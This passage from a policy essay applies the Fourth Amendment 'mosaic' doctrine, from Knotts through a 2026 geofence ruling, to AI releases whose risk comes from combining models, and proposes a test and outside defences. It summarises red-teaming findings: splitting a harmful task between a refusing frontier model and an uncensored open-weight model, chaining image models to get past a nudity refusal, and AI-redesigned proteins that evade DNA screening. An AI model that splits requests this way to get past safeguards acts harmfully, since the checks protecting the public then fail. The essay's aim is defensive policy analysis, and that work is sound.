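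Figures from the later cases support this objection. The cell-tower records in Carpenter gave the phone's location about 101 times a day, or about 707 times a week. The Google records in Chatrie typically contained 720 readings a day, each far more precise, so one day of them held slightly more readings than a week of the older records.

Kerr next asked which methods to count together. Besides tracking the Jeep, investigators had followed Antoine Jones in person, filmed his nightclub's entrance and collected four months of his phone's location records. If police use GPS for six days, cell-tower records for three and personal observation for one, a court could count ten days in total, or it could treat each method separately and find that none reached a seven-day threshold. It would also have to decide whether to include drones, number-plate cameras or credit card statements. If state and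 federal investigators each track a person for five days, perhaps without knowing about each other, the court would have to decide whether to add the two periods together.

Accumulation also makes it hard to say when the police did something wrong. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Rules Against Long Term Warrantless GPS Tracking Of Suspect* (2010) describes how the first day of tracking is lawful when it ends but becomes unlawful later if the tracking continues. Suppose police track someone for ten days under a seven-day limit and find evidence of a crime on the second day. A court could exclude all ten days of evidence, including what police collected lawfully, or exclude only the last three days, in which case police lose little by continuing past the limit.

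Kerr thought courts might eventually answer all these questions, but only after the technology in question had become obsolete.

### Replies to Kerr

Supporters of the mosaic theory mostly replied that judges apply vague standards all the time. Kerr quoted one group of scholars who wrote that answering such puzzles "is why we have judges". He found this unconvincing because the experts who recommended the theory wouldn't say how to apply it.

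A better reply is that some cases are clear even though the boundary isn't. Few people would equate 28 days of constant tracking with watching one trip to the shops, and police who aren't sure can apply for a warrant, as the investigators of Antoine Jones did. Judging each step separately also has a serious flaw, because it puts no limit on how much police can learn by repeating a lawful step.

Lawmakers could also set the limits. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, drafted a model statute with different requirements for different kinds and lengths of surveillance, using periods such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. Kerr agrees that legislatures can set arbitrary limits more easily than courts and change them as technology changes, but he worries that if courts adopted a mosaic rule, Congress would see less need to act. A statute would also still need rules on gaps in surveillance and on combining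 surveillance methods.

Kerr's solution was to treat a given technique as always a search or never one. He took Katz as the model because the Supreme Court had brought all bugging of a phone in private use under the Fourth Amendment in that case, regardless of how long the recording was. Kerr thought that if GPS tracking had made the police too powerful, the justices should overturn Knotts completely instead of keeping it for short trips.

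### Two hours near a credit union

In May 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been using a phone. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to provide data on phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. They sent it to Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, for users who had switched it on.

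Google first gave the police data without names on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. The police chose nine, and Google provided two hours of their movements, including those outside that area. The police then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom the federal government charged with the robbery.

The government argued that obtaining two hours of data was not a search because the data revealed too little about a person's life. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected this argument because even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer. Police could also choose the most revealing hours, for example by asking who attended a political rally.

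Kagan argued more broadly that the Fourth Amendment has never exempted a search for being small. An officer who barely opens a front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in Katz counted as a search even though they lasted just 18 minutes. A short period is even less of a safeguard when police can choose it afterwards from a record of everywhere a person has been, because they could ignore months of data and still get exactly the two hours they wanted.

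Kagan also asked how a minimum period would work. If the limit were six hours, police might request data from 6 a.m. to noon and again from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., which would give them 12 hours of a person's day with only a half-hour gap. If state and federal authorities were both investigating, they might get twice as much. These examples closely resemble Kerr's from 14 years earlier.

Kerr supported the government in this case, but for a different reason. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) argued that there was probably no search because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. He advised the justices not to base their decision on the short duration.

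Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, which made the judgment 6 to 3, but would have treated the records as Chatrie's property. He asked why following someone electronically for an hour or two should invade their privacy when an officer could do the same in person. The majority's answer depends on what else the technology can do. An officer can't go back in time or follow everyone at once, and is unlikely to follow a person into a private home.

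The table shows how the length of tracking varied across the cases.

| Case | Method | Length | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knotts (1983) | Radio beeper | One car journey | No |
| Maynard (2010) | GPS tracker | 28 days | Yes, because of the accumulation |
| Cuevas-Perez (2011) | GPS tracker | 60 hours | No warrant needed; later set aside |
| Jones (2012) | Same tracker as in Maynard | 28 days | Yes, because of the installation; five justices also objected to the tracking |
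| Carpenter (2018) | Cell-tower records | Seven days | Yes; shorter periods left open |
| Chatrie (2026) | Google Location History | Two hours | Yes, whatever the length |

### The dissent

Alito, who had objected to four weeks of tracking in the Jones case, thought two hours was far too short to matter. He also noted that the circle centred on a credit union, a public place, and that people can use a phone without switching on Location History. If police learned about someone's movements inside a private place, he would have excluded only that evidence. Kagan answered that police can't know in advance what they will find, so the same request can't be a search for one person and not for another.

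Alito admitted that a minimum period leads to awkward questions, but blamed the Carpenter decision for creating them. He argued that protecting a category of information only replaces one problem with another, since courts must then decide what belongs in it. Under older cases that the majority left in place, police can obtain a person's bank records without a warrant because the person has shared them with the bank. Yet card payments can also reveal visits to a psychiatrist or a clinic. Alito asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Apple Pay, which can record both a payment and a place.

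This is the strongest part of the dissent. The majority said it treated location records differently because they are unusually revealing and people don't really choose to share them. Judges will have to decide how far both points apply to other kinds of data, and those decisions may be as hard as choosing a number of days. But a court can decide once whether Apple Pay records should be treated the same way, and police will then know the answer before they make a request. Under a limit on accumulation, police have to work out the total in every investigation.

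Justice Amy Coney Barrett had no objection to Carpenter but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

### Did Chatrie end the mosaic approach?

Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it mainly "a modest and incremental expansion" of Carpenter that removes the time limit. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), thinks it extends Carpenter significantly. Kerr called the opinion "surprising" and "expansive" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. Another law firm, Stevens & Lee, suggests in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the decision may be "the practical end" of the mosaic theory, since there is little left to add up if obtaining two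 hours of location data is already a search.

Stevens & Lee are probably right that, for phone location records from companies, police no longer need to ask how much is too much before deciding whether the Fourth Amendment applies. But the majority didn't overrule Knotts or say when repeated use of street cameras or number-plate readers becomes a search. Someone who objects to a year of number-plate records would still need to argue that the accumulated records amount to a search.

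The mosaic idea also helps explain why the majority protected location records. In Carpenter, the justices worried about police having "the whole" of a person's movements, and Kagan compared access to everyone's location history to a "virtual panopticon", a prison in which guards can watch every inmate. A single reading that places a phone near a bank is usually harmless, but the majority protected it because it belongs to a collection that could reveal almost everything about a person's life. Judges therefore still consider accumulation when they choose which kinds of information to protect, even if they no longer measure it in each investigation.

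The practical effect is uncertain too. Google moved Location History onto users' devices in 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. But the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many other apps, such as Starbucks's, still collect location data.

### A limit on the total, or protection from the first piece

These cases show two ways to deal with pieces that are dangerous together. One is to allow each piece but limit the total. The other is to identify a sensitive kind of piece and protect every example of it, including the first. People deciding on AI releases face a similar choice.

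A limit on the total allows small, harmless uses. It works best when the pieces are similar and one institution can count them all, as when the hospital kept a privacy budget for its patients' data. Police surveillance meets neither condition, because investigators use many methods and several agencies may follow the same person. People can also get around a limit by dividing a large request into smaller ones, as in the missile silo example, where someone could ask for several short lists instead of a long one.

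Protecting a whole category removes the need to count pieces and the incentive to divide requests. But it also covers many pieces that would never have contributed to harm, and it can miss a mosaic made of other material. In Ginsburg's example, someone with a woman's bank records could see payments to the gynaecologist and the baby supply shop and draw the same conclusion without using any location data.

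How much an overly broad category matters depends on what protection requires. In Chatrie the majority allowed police to obtain location records if they had a good reason and, in most cases, a judge's approval, with an exception for emergencies. It left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether this warrant was valid. The police had applied for a warrant before anyone knew whether they needed one, so the rule would have added little to their work. An outright ban would have been much harder to justify, because it would have stopped the police from using two hours of data to look for a bank robber.

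## Which parts of this legal reasoning fit AI models?

The basic idea of the mosaic theory fits AI models well, because a model's risk can depend on what people combine it with. But judges have tended to accept that idea without details, which is a poor fit because an official could make the same claim about almost any model. The most useful parts to borrow are the demands from critics and some judges, such as that the government explain how the harm would happen and check what is already public.

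### Who has applied this reasoning to AI?

Zhang and Henderson come closest to this question in *AI “Born Secret”?*, which examines whether the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 could apply to AI models. Under that law, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if a student works it out independently. The ordinary rule on compilations is narrower. Quist points out that officials could classify only information that the government owned, produced or controlled, and the present order keeps that condition. A private company's model would therefore normally fall outside the rule.

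Zhang and Henderson rely on the 1979 case *United States v. Progressive*. Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and government employees, then written a magazine article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government argued that even though the underlying science was public, the article presented "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge blocked publication. Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat a model's answer the same way if it assembled public facts into instructions for a bomb. If people could extract such instructions from an open-weight model, the weights might count as secret. With a hosted model that filters its answers, perhaps only the answers would count as secret.

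The case also shows how this kind of secrecy can fail. The government dropped it after another newspaper published a letter about building the bomb (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest focusing on later steps towards a weapon instead.

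Most of their argument concerns facts that a single model puts together. They come closer to addressing combined harm when they recommend that the government evaluate AI systems that could reconstruct secrets by using tools, but they don't say how to judge a model and a tool that different people released.

Other writers treat AI as something that assembles mosaics. In a DefenseScoop (2024) report, a Pentagon official named Lugo theorised that language models could combine unclassified data into something classified, but doubted that anyone could trust the result. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) cites Pozen's work on the mosaic theory and studies AI agents whose separate web searches can together reveal a company's private information. A narrower March 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) explains which AI systems officials may put secrets into and doesn't mention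 compilations.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reached a similar conclusion without relying on secrecy law. It considers the single model a poor target for regulation because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software.

The test proposed below applies the conditions for classifying a compilation, by analogy, to the release of AI models. Nobody seems to have done this before. No law requires the test, and a court might not accept it.

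### The order against Fable 5

A recent US order shows the problems such a test should prevent. On June 12, 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later and Anthropic restored access.

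*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a dispute over the safeguards of one model, Fable, that raised questions that also matter for combinations of models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, that the government already knew about them, and that other public models such as GPT-5.5 posed the same problem. If Anthropic was right, removing Fable prevented very little harm.

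Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the government was dealing with a real emergency or punishing Anthropic. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals from every country. It also didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

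Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told lawmakers that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When they asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department, S&P Global reports. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" and argued that Congress should set standards and a process.

### A test with seven conditions

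Suppose a developer or regulator wants to restrict a release because of what people could do with the new model and something else. Under the proposed test, the decision-maker would have to:

1. name the other model or tool;
2. show that the combination gives an ability that none of the parts gives alone;
3. show that the other parts are available or soon will be;
4. check that the new model has no ready substitute;
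5. restrict the piece that matters most;
6. give reasons that an outsider can review;
7. set a date for reviewing the decision.

Naming the other part answers Pozen's objection that nobody can disprove a vague mosaic claim. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a Supreme Court case that Mark and Scher discuss, indirectly supports this condition. A charity wanted to teach law and peaceful conflict resolution to two groups that the United States had designated as terrorist organisations. The Court upheld a ban on this, reasoning that even harmless help could strengthen a group's violent work. That reasoning is close to a claim of combined harm, but the ban covered only designated groups, so people could find out whom they mustn't help. For AI, the decision-maker could name a kind of tool, such as programs that design proteins, but "other AI systems" would be too broad.

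The requirement that a combination of models have a new ability comes from the compilation rule, under which a collection must reveal something that its items don't. Testers can check for a new ability by comparing the combination with the two single-model baselines that Jones and colleagues used. The decision-maker should also say in advance how far the combination must outperform those baselines, perhaps by 20 percentage points. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, and it should be lower for a harm that could kill thousands of people. But without one, developers would have to guess how large a difference counts, just as officials had to guess what "substantially complete" meant.

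A new model is more dangerous if attackers can already get the other part of the combination, but restricting it achieves little if they can already get something equivalent to it. Quist made the same point about secrets that an adversary can obtain without spying, and American export rules have an exception for widely disseminated software, according to Harvard Law Review. The law firm Paul, Weiss doubted that the Mythos models would remain unique for long.

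However, if any similar model counts as a substitute, two developers could each excuse themselves by pointing to the other, like the mine operators in the asbestos example. A model should therefore count as a substitute only if it works about as well in the same combination and is as easy for an attacker to get and use. When two such models are due for release at about the same time, a regulator should judge them together.

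The keystone principle is that officials must protect at least one key piece of a secret. For AI, this suggests restricting one part of the combination and leaving the rest alone. Among the parts that someone can still control, the best choice is usually the one whose restriction prevents the most harm for the least loss. Restricting one function or group of users may be enough.

This would also help a government defend its decision in court. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous models, think the US Constitution probably doesn't protect model weights as speech, but may protect training methods and what people write with models. They advise lawmakers to assume strong protection. A rule that restricts speech because of its content must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored, meaning it shouldn't cover much more or less than it needs to.

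Mark and Scher also list four safeguards that courts expect when officials license speech in advance: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The safeguards would be sensible outside the United States too. When evidence would be dangerous to publish because it amounts to instructions, an independent tester could repeat the experiment in private and publish only the scores. In an emergency, a regulator could act first and give its reasons within two weeks.

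American classification guides must be reviewed at least every five years, which is much too long an interval for AI. A restriction could instead end after six months unless the decision-maker repeats the tests and renews it. If the restriction is holding back open weights, the new tests should finish before the restriction ends.

### Three hypothetical releases

The figures in this table are invented. They show how often testers complete a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one.

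| New release | Other part | Best result with one part alone | Best combination already available | Combination with the new release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | Open-weight model without refusals | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Small open-weight model with weak refusals | Existing hosted frontier model | 5% | 35% | 36% |
| Biological design tool | General model that can run it | 6% | 10% | 42% |

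All three combinations score at least 20 points higher than their parts, so each gives a new ability. The last two columns show whether the new release has a substitute. The frontier model adds 25 points to what people can already do and the design tool adds 32, but the small open-weight model adds only 1.

Nobody can recall the open-weight model, so the hosted frontier model is the only part that anyone can still restrict. Its developer could publish a list of advanced security tasks, allow them only for customers whose work it has checked, and review the limit after six months. This restriction would pass the test, but it might not work very well, because Brown and colleagues found that a standard safety classifier could barely distinguish an attacker's partial requests from harmless ones.

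A ban on all foreign users would fail for overbreadth, since most of them have nothing to do with the harm. A ban on "help that could contribute to a cyberattack" would fail for vagueness, because it could cover almost any programming advice. If a competitor released an equally useful model without the same restriction, the restriction would also lose its justification, unless a regulator applied it to both models.

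The small open-weight model contributes mainly its willingness to comply, which attackers can get from many other models, so its developer should be free to publish it. A rule against "models with weak refusals" would be vague unless it said how to measure weakness. It would also be too broad, because people can easily remove the refusals of most open-weight models.

The answer would change if the small model had an unusual skill that raised the combined score from 35% to 60%. Its developer should then hold back the weights during the review. A rule based on size would miss such a model. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a January 2025 American export rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights. The rule would not have covered a small open-weight model, both because of its size and because its weights were published. The government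 withdrew the rule that May.

The biological design tool is the part to restrict, because general models that can run scientific software are already widespread. Its developer could keep the most dangerous function on its own computers, give vetted laboratories access to it, and publish the rest. This restriction would pass the test, but a ban on "biological AI tools" would fail because it would cover more than a thousand existing tools, many of them useful and probably harmless.

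Real evidence is much less clear than these invented numbers. Wang and colleagues' study of general models with biological tools couldn't separate the effect of combining them from the effect of extra attempts. Anyone wanting to restrict a real design tool would need a better experiment first.

The most important part to control might be a physical material rather than an AI model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, which software lacks. But making a biological weapon involves physical materials. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders. Screening might prevent more harm than restricting the AI tool, and burden researchers less.

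### Where the analogy breaks

A government can withhold its own records, but many companies and countries release AI models. If one country holds back a design tool, a laboratory elsewhere may publish a similar one. The test accounts for substitutes, but it doesn't give a regulator power over a foreign developer. Paul, Weiss also warns that orders issued after a release may not work when the model is open.

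A model also differs from most secrets because it is a general ability rather than a fact, and more computing power can make it more capable without any change to its weights. The location of a missile silo doesn't become more revealing in this way. Goemans and colleagues describe a small model, Qwen3-4B, that matched larger reasoning models when researchers let it do more computation for each answer. A test result can therefore go out of date even if nobody releases anything new.

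Just Security makes a related point about export rules. Lawmakers designed them for separate transfers of things like technical drawings, and it isn't clear what a hosted model transfers when someone uses it. Harvard Law Review considers whether access amounts to an export because users can train their own model on the answers. This is a mosaic argument, since many harmless answers add up to a partial copy of the model's ability.

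The essay is sceptical because export rules don't treat sharing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though an expert could reconstruct some of that code with a lot of work. This is a good argument about the wording of the rules, but experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that the danger is real.

The benefits lost through a restriction differ too. The public loses very little when one navy travel record is withheld, but the Fable order cut off every customer. The compilation rule addresses damage and doesn't mention benefits, so anyone borrowing it for AI has to add them. A restriction that slightly reduces a risk but stops valuable medical research should fail even if it meets the other conditions.

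Nearly every capable model can also complete some harmful combination, so the criterion "could contribute to a dangerous combination" excludes almost none of them. Officials can argue about whether a parking permit would help a spy, but a model that writes good code would obviously help a hacker. The test therefore depends heavily on the size of the new ability and the lack of substitutes. If regulators relax these conditions, the test becomes as broad as the claims that Pozen criticised.

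Finally, developers may use the argument to their own advantage. A company that sells hosted models could call its open-weight competitors dangerous because they comply with harmful requests, and those competitors could reply that the hosted models supply the skill. The same experiment supports both claims. A company in a hurry to release could also ignore combinations. Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing can favour established companies and reduce competition. Regulators should accept evidence from competitors, but have someone independent repeat the tests before acting on it.

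### Combinations that nobody has named

The opposite objection is that the test demands too much. Goemans and colleagues argue that developers can't predict every way people will use their models. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Some of the things a model could be combined with are secret, such as a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws or its data on dangerous pathogens. A developer can't test its model with those, and may not know they exist.

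The objection is correct that a test based on named combinations will miss some harmful ones. But if an unnamed combination were enough to block a release, a regulator could block any capable model, and the developer could not rebut the claim. The Third Circuit accepted a similar argument for closing deportation hearings, and its decision left no clear limit on secrecy.

Decision-makers can reduce the problem by naming kinds of tools and paying skilled testers to look for new combinations. They should probably start with frontier models. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most impressive AI systems were built on frontier or near-frontier models, which suggests that the underlying model still matters a great deal. But they add that as widely available models improve, more people will be able to use them dangerously, so testing only frontier models won't be enough for long.

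The objection deserves more weight when the developer can't correct a mistake. The provider of a hosted model can add limits when someone discovers a dangerous combination, so the possibility of one is a weak reason to delay release. The objection is much stronger for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall published weights. It could justify an exception to the test, a single delay of perhaps three months during which the developer offers hosted access and outsiders look for dangerous combinations. If they find none, the developer can publish the weights. The outsiders may still have missed something, but a longer delay would need evidence of a particular danger.

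## What can be done when the combination could not be foreseen?

When nobody can predict which models an attacker will combine, the most useful defences are probably those that work whichever models the attacker picks. This is consistent with *AI safety is not a model property*, in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a model is safe depends on where and how people use it, so defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

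Disinformation is another example besides phishing. Research on vaccine hesitancy found that true but misleading posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones. Someone could therefore use a model that never writes a false sentence to help mislead people, by asking it for accurate summaries of real news stories and adding the misleading context elsewhere.

When someone combines models to cause harm, the capable model often gets only the harmless part of the job. Defences outside the models act on the result instead. Suppose a scam has to get past an email scanner, a browser's list of harmful websites and a bank's fraud check, and each stops half of all attempts. If the three work independently, one attempt in eight succeeds, however many models the swindler used. In practice more will succeed, because a swindler who can beat one check is more likely to beat the others.

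### The exceptions, and the problem of recall

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception to their argument for copyrighted text that a model has memorised, as well as for sexual images of children. They first included intimate images of people who haven't consented, then withdrew the example because a model can't determine whether someone has consented. They still think many developers are right to block all nude images, since users lose much less from this than they would if all emails were blocked.

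Combining models can defeat even this kind of refusal. In image experiments by Jones and colleagues, DALL-E 3 refused to produce nudity but generated clothed pictures, which Stable Diffusion then altered to add nudity.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that nobody can recall open weights. Princeton Engineering (2024) cites a closed Microsoft model that people used to make nude images of Taylor Swift. The flaw was quickly fixed, but an open model can't be fixed this way because users can remove its safeguards. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. It adds that nobody has worked out how to verify that someone has deleted a model.

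This reply is right about recall, but being able to recall models doesn't make them better at recognising misuse. It affects timing, because the provider of a hosted model can restrict it while others build defences, whereas the defences against an open-weight model have to be ready before its release. Defences also take money and effort, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that most of this burden falls on the rest of society.

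How much it matters that a model cannot be recalled depends on the harm. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but substantial risk in making intimate images. Their judgement about software flaws is now out of date, because Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes.

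### Testing again when a new model appears

A developer can't foresee next year's models, but it can keep testing, as Jones and colleagues advise, and try its own model with each important new one soon after that model comes out. If a new pair turns out to be dangerous, the provider of a hosted model can limit the function that attackers need.

Testing a company's hosted models with each significant new outside model takes far less work than testing every possible combination. If a significant outside model appeared every two weeks, a company with three hosted models would have 78 new pairs to test in a year (3 × 26), most of them with automated tests it already has. It would still miss harms that need three models, or that depend on a way of dividing the work that its testers didn't think of.

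It is hard to decide which releases are significant, because capability alone is a poor guide. On the hacking tasks that Jones and colleagues set, even the small Claude 3 Haiku raised Mixtral's success rate from 11% to 18%, about two thirds of the gain that Opus gave. That increase is uncertain, but it suggests that adding a fairly weak model can help. A model that merely explains things well could also be useful to an attacker, for instance by turning long server logs into something a weaker model can process.

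A developer should probably test again when another company releases a model that leads in any dangerous skill or combines moderate skill with few refusals. Kimi K3, for example, refused nothing in the main test that Wang and colleagues ran on dangerous protein changes. Its weights became public on July 27, 2026 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*), and any company with a hosted model that is good at biology would have had reason to test the two together that week. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy automatically requires new tests when another company releases a model, so there is no record yet of how well this would work.

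Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can always misuse a model, so instead of testing whether they can, testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They also want outsiders to lead the work, because a developer that builds a powerful hacking system from its own model and finds that it works may have no way to prevent the misuse, and is therefore better off not knowing.

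The amount of warning such tests give is less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay, puts the best open models about six months behind closed ones, longer than Epoch AI's estimate of four. It counts those months as time to prepare in case open models try to take over, but considers misuse by people more troubling. The warning may be shorter for combined harm, because the open-weight model has to do only the easier part of the task. An attacker can use it with a new frontier model the day that model comes out.

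### Restricting specialised tools

An attacker who needs a specialised tool can often choose among many general models but only a few suitable tools. Restricting the tool could therefore block combinations with general models that don't exist yet. The tool's developer could run it as a hosted service, keep records of what users ask it to do, and give accounts only to users whose identity it has checked, such as a university laboratory working on vaccines.

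This measure has a good chance of working for new tools, but it comes too late for many existing ones. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. Many of these tools come from university groups, which publish their code so that other scientists can check and build on it. These groups would need money to run a secure service for years, and scientists in poorer countries might find it harder to prove who they are.

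Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data and then publish the weights. The computer scientist Stephen Casper said in a talk, summarised in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), that curating the data makes a model roughly ten times more resistant to tampering. But he said current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile training, which is very little. A user may also be able to get the missing facts from another model and paste them in.

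### Checks where digital work becomes physical

A design for a dangerous organism does no harm while it exists only on a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the hard part for would-be bioterrorists is the physical work, not the information. Some of that work depends on suppliers, who can refuse an order without knowing which models the customer used.

Synthetic DNA is the best-known example. Many companies that make it compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. If a sequence matches, a specialist reviews the order before the company ships it.

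In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI programs could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team made no proteins. It worked with suppliers to update the software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This is encouraging evidence for outside defences, because the suppliers could fix the weakness without restricting any model. It also shows that such defences need regular testing against new tools.

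A customer can also split an order among several suppliers so that each part looks harmless. Each supplier may then screen its own part correctly while nobody examines the whole order. AI companies have the same problem with divided requests.

Suppliers could address this with a shared screening service that compares recent orders from all of them. Cryptography can limit how much the service learns about ordinary orders, which matters to drug companies with trade secrets. But customers could avoid the service by using a supplier that hasn't joined, so governments would probably have to require suppliers to join, ideally in many countries. Checking customers helps too, since a customer with no laboratory or research purpose looks suspicious even if the order is small.

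In hacking, the closest thing to a DNA supplier is the software that attackers want to break into, because its owners can repair its flaws. A fast repair protects only the people who install it, but it protects them against every combination of models that relies on that flaw.

### Sharing what each company sees

Suppose one person asks company A's model for a program that lists the computers on a network, and company B's model for a program that copies files quietly. Either request alone could come from an ordinary technician. An investigator who had both companies' records and knew that the same person made both requests might have good reason to look further.

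Some evidence suggests that reviewing records works within one company. Narayanan and Kapoor mention efforts by Microsoft and OpenAI to detect and disrupt hacking groups that were using language models. They consider this much easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from an account and may know about an attack that has already happened. They add that developers publish too little for anyone to tell how well monitoring works overall.

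Sharing between companies is newer. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. Companies can fairly safely share a description of a method, such as a typical way of dividing a hacking task. But to connect two halves of one attack, they would need to match accounts, for example by payment details. That poses a much greater risk to privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles.

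Mistakes would also be common. Suppose a matching system covers 100 million users, 100 of whom are attackers, and flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be an attacker. Companies should therefore share account details only after an analyst has found other evidence against the account, and should delete any details they receive that don't help identify an attacker.

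Sharing records between companies does not work when the attacker runs one of the models on their own computer, because no company has a record of that part of the work.

Companies may also worry about antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

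The lawsuit is about slowing development, which would affect what customers can buy. Warning a competitor about a hacker is different. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law if the sharing was properly designed. Similar guidance on sharing information about AI misuse would remove much of the legal doubt.

The problem is harder when two companies discover that their models are dangerous together. One of them has to restrict something, but if they decide between themselves which functions each will stop offering, they are agreeing to limit their products. It would be safer to give the evidence to a regulator and let it decide.

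### Controls on hosting and distribution

A model whose weights take up a terabyte is too large for an ordinary laptop, so even when its weights are public, most people who want to use it rent computers or go through a company that hosts it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

Such a rule could be particularly useful against combined harm. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the open-weight model did the openly harmful part of the task, so its host would have had better evidence than the frontier model's provider. A routing platform, which passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, might see both parts of the task. An attacker could avoid this by using separate accounts or running a smaller model at home.

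Websites that distribute model weights could also help. Casper found about 7,000 models on one such site, Hugging Face, that people had explicitly trained to lack safeguards. Users could find them by searching for words like "uncensored". The site could remove the most dangerous of these models, or at least stop recommending them. Existing copies would remain, but the models would be harder to get for people with little skill, who gain most from a ready-to-use model.

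Governments could go further and ban models that fail safety reviews. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory reviews are ineffective without such bans. It also quotes Tony Peng, who reports on AI, objecting that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would mainly stop legitimate companies and researchers. Peng is probably right that a ban wouldn't stop determined attackers, though it could still keep a model off large American platforms. But a ban would be hard to justify for a model that is dangerous only in combination with others, since most of its users would never combine it that way.

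*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), published by Lawfare in September, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosted models are easier to control than published weights, although the legal basis for controlling access to them is disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order against Fable 5, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. The firm warns that if the government can regulate remote access to a model, its powers could extend to many activities that export rules haven't covered before.

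Controls may also push users towards the models that governments can control least. A July 2026 article in Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, the largest routing platform, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. It argues that American chip restrictions may have sped up the loss of the lead they were meant to protect. The figures don't prove this, because the Chinese models were also cheap and good. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) also concludes that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

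Export rules are poorly suited to preventing combined harm because they sort people by nationality or location. An attacker inside the United States can combine an American hosted model with a Chinese open-weight one without exporting anything. An analysis in Just Security calls controls on open models porous and favors choosing how to release each model according to its own risks. That approach is better, provided that those risks include what people could do by combining the model with other models.

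### How separate mistakes could lead to one attack

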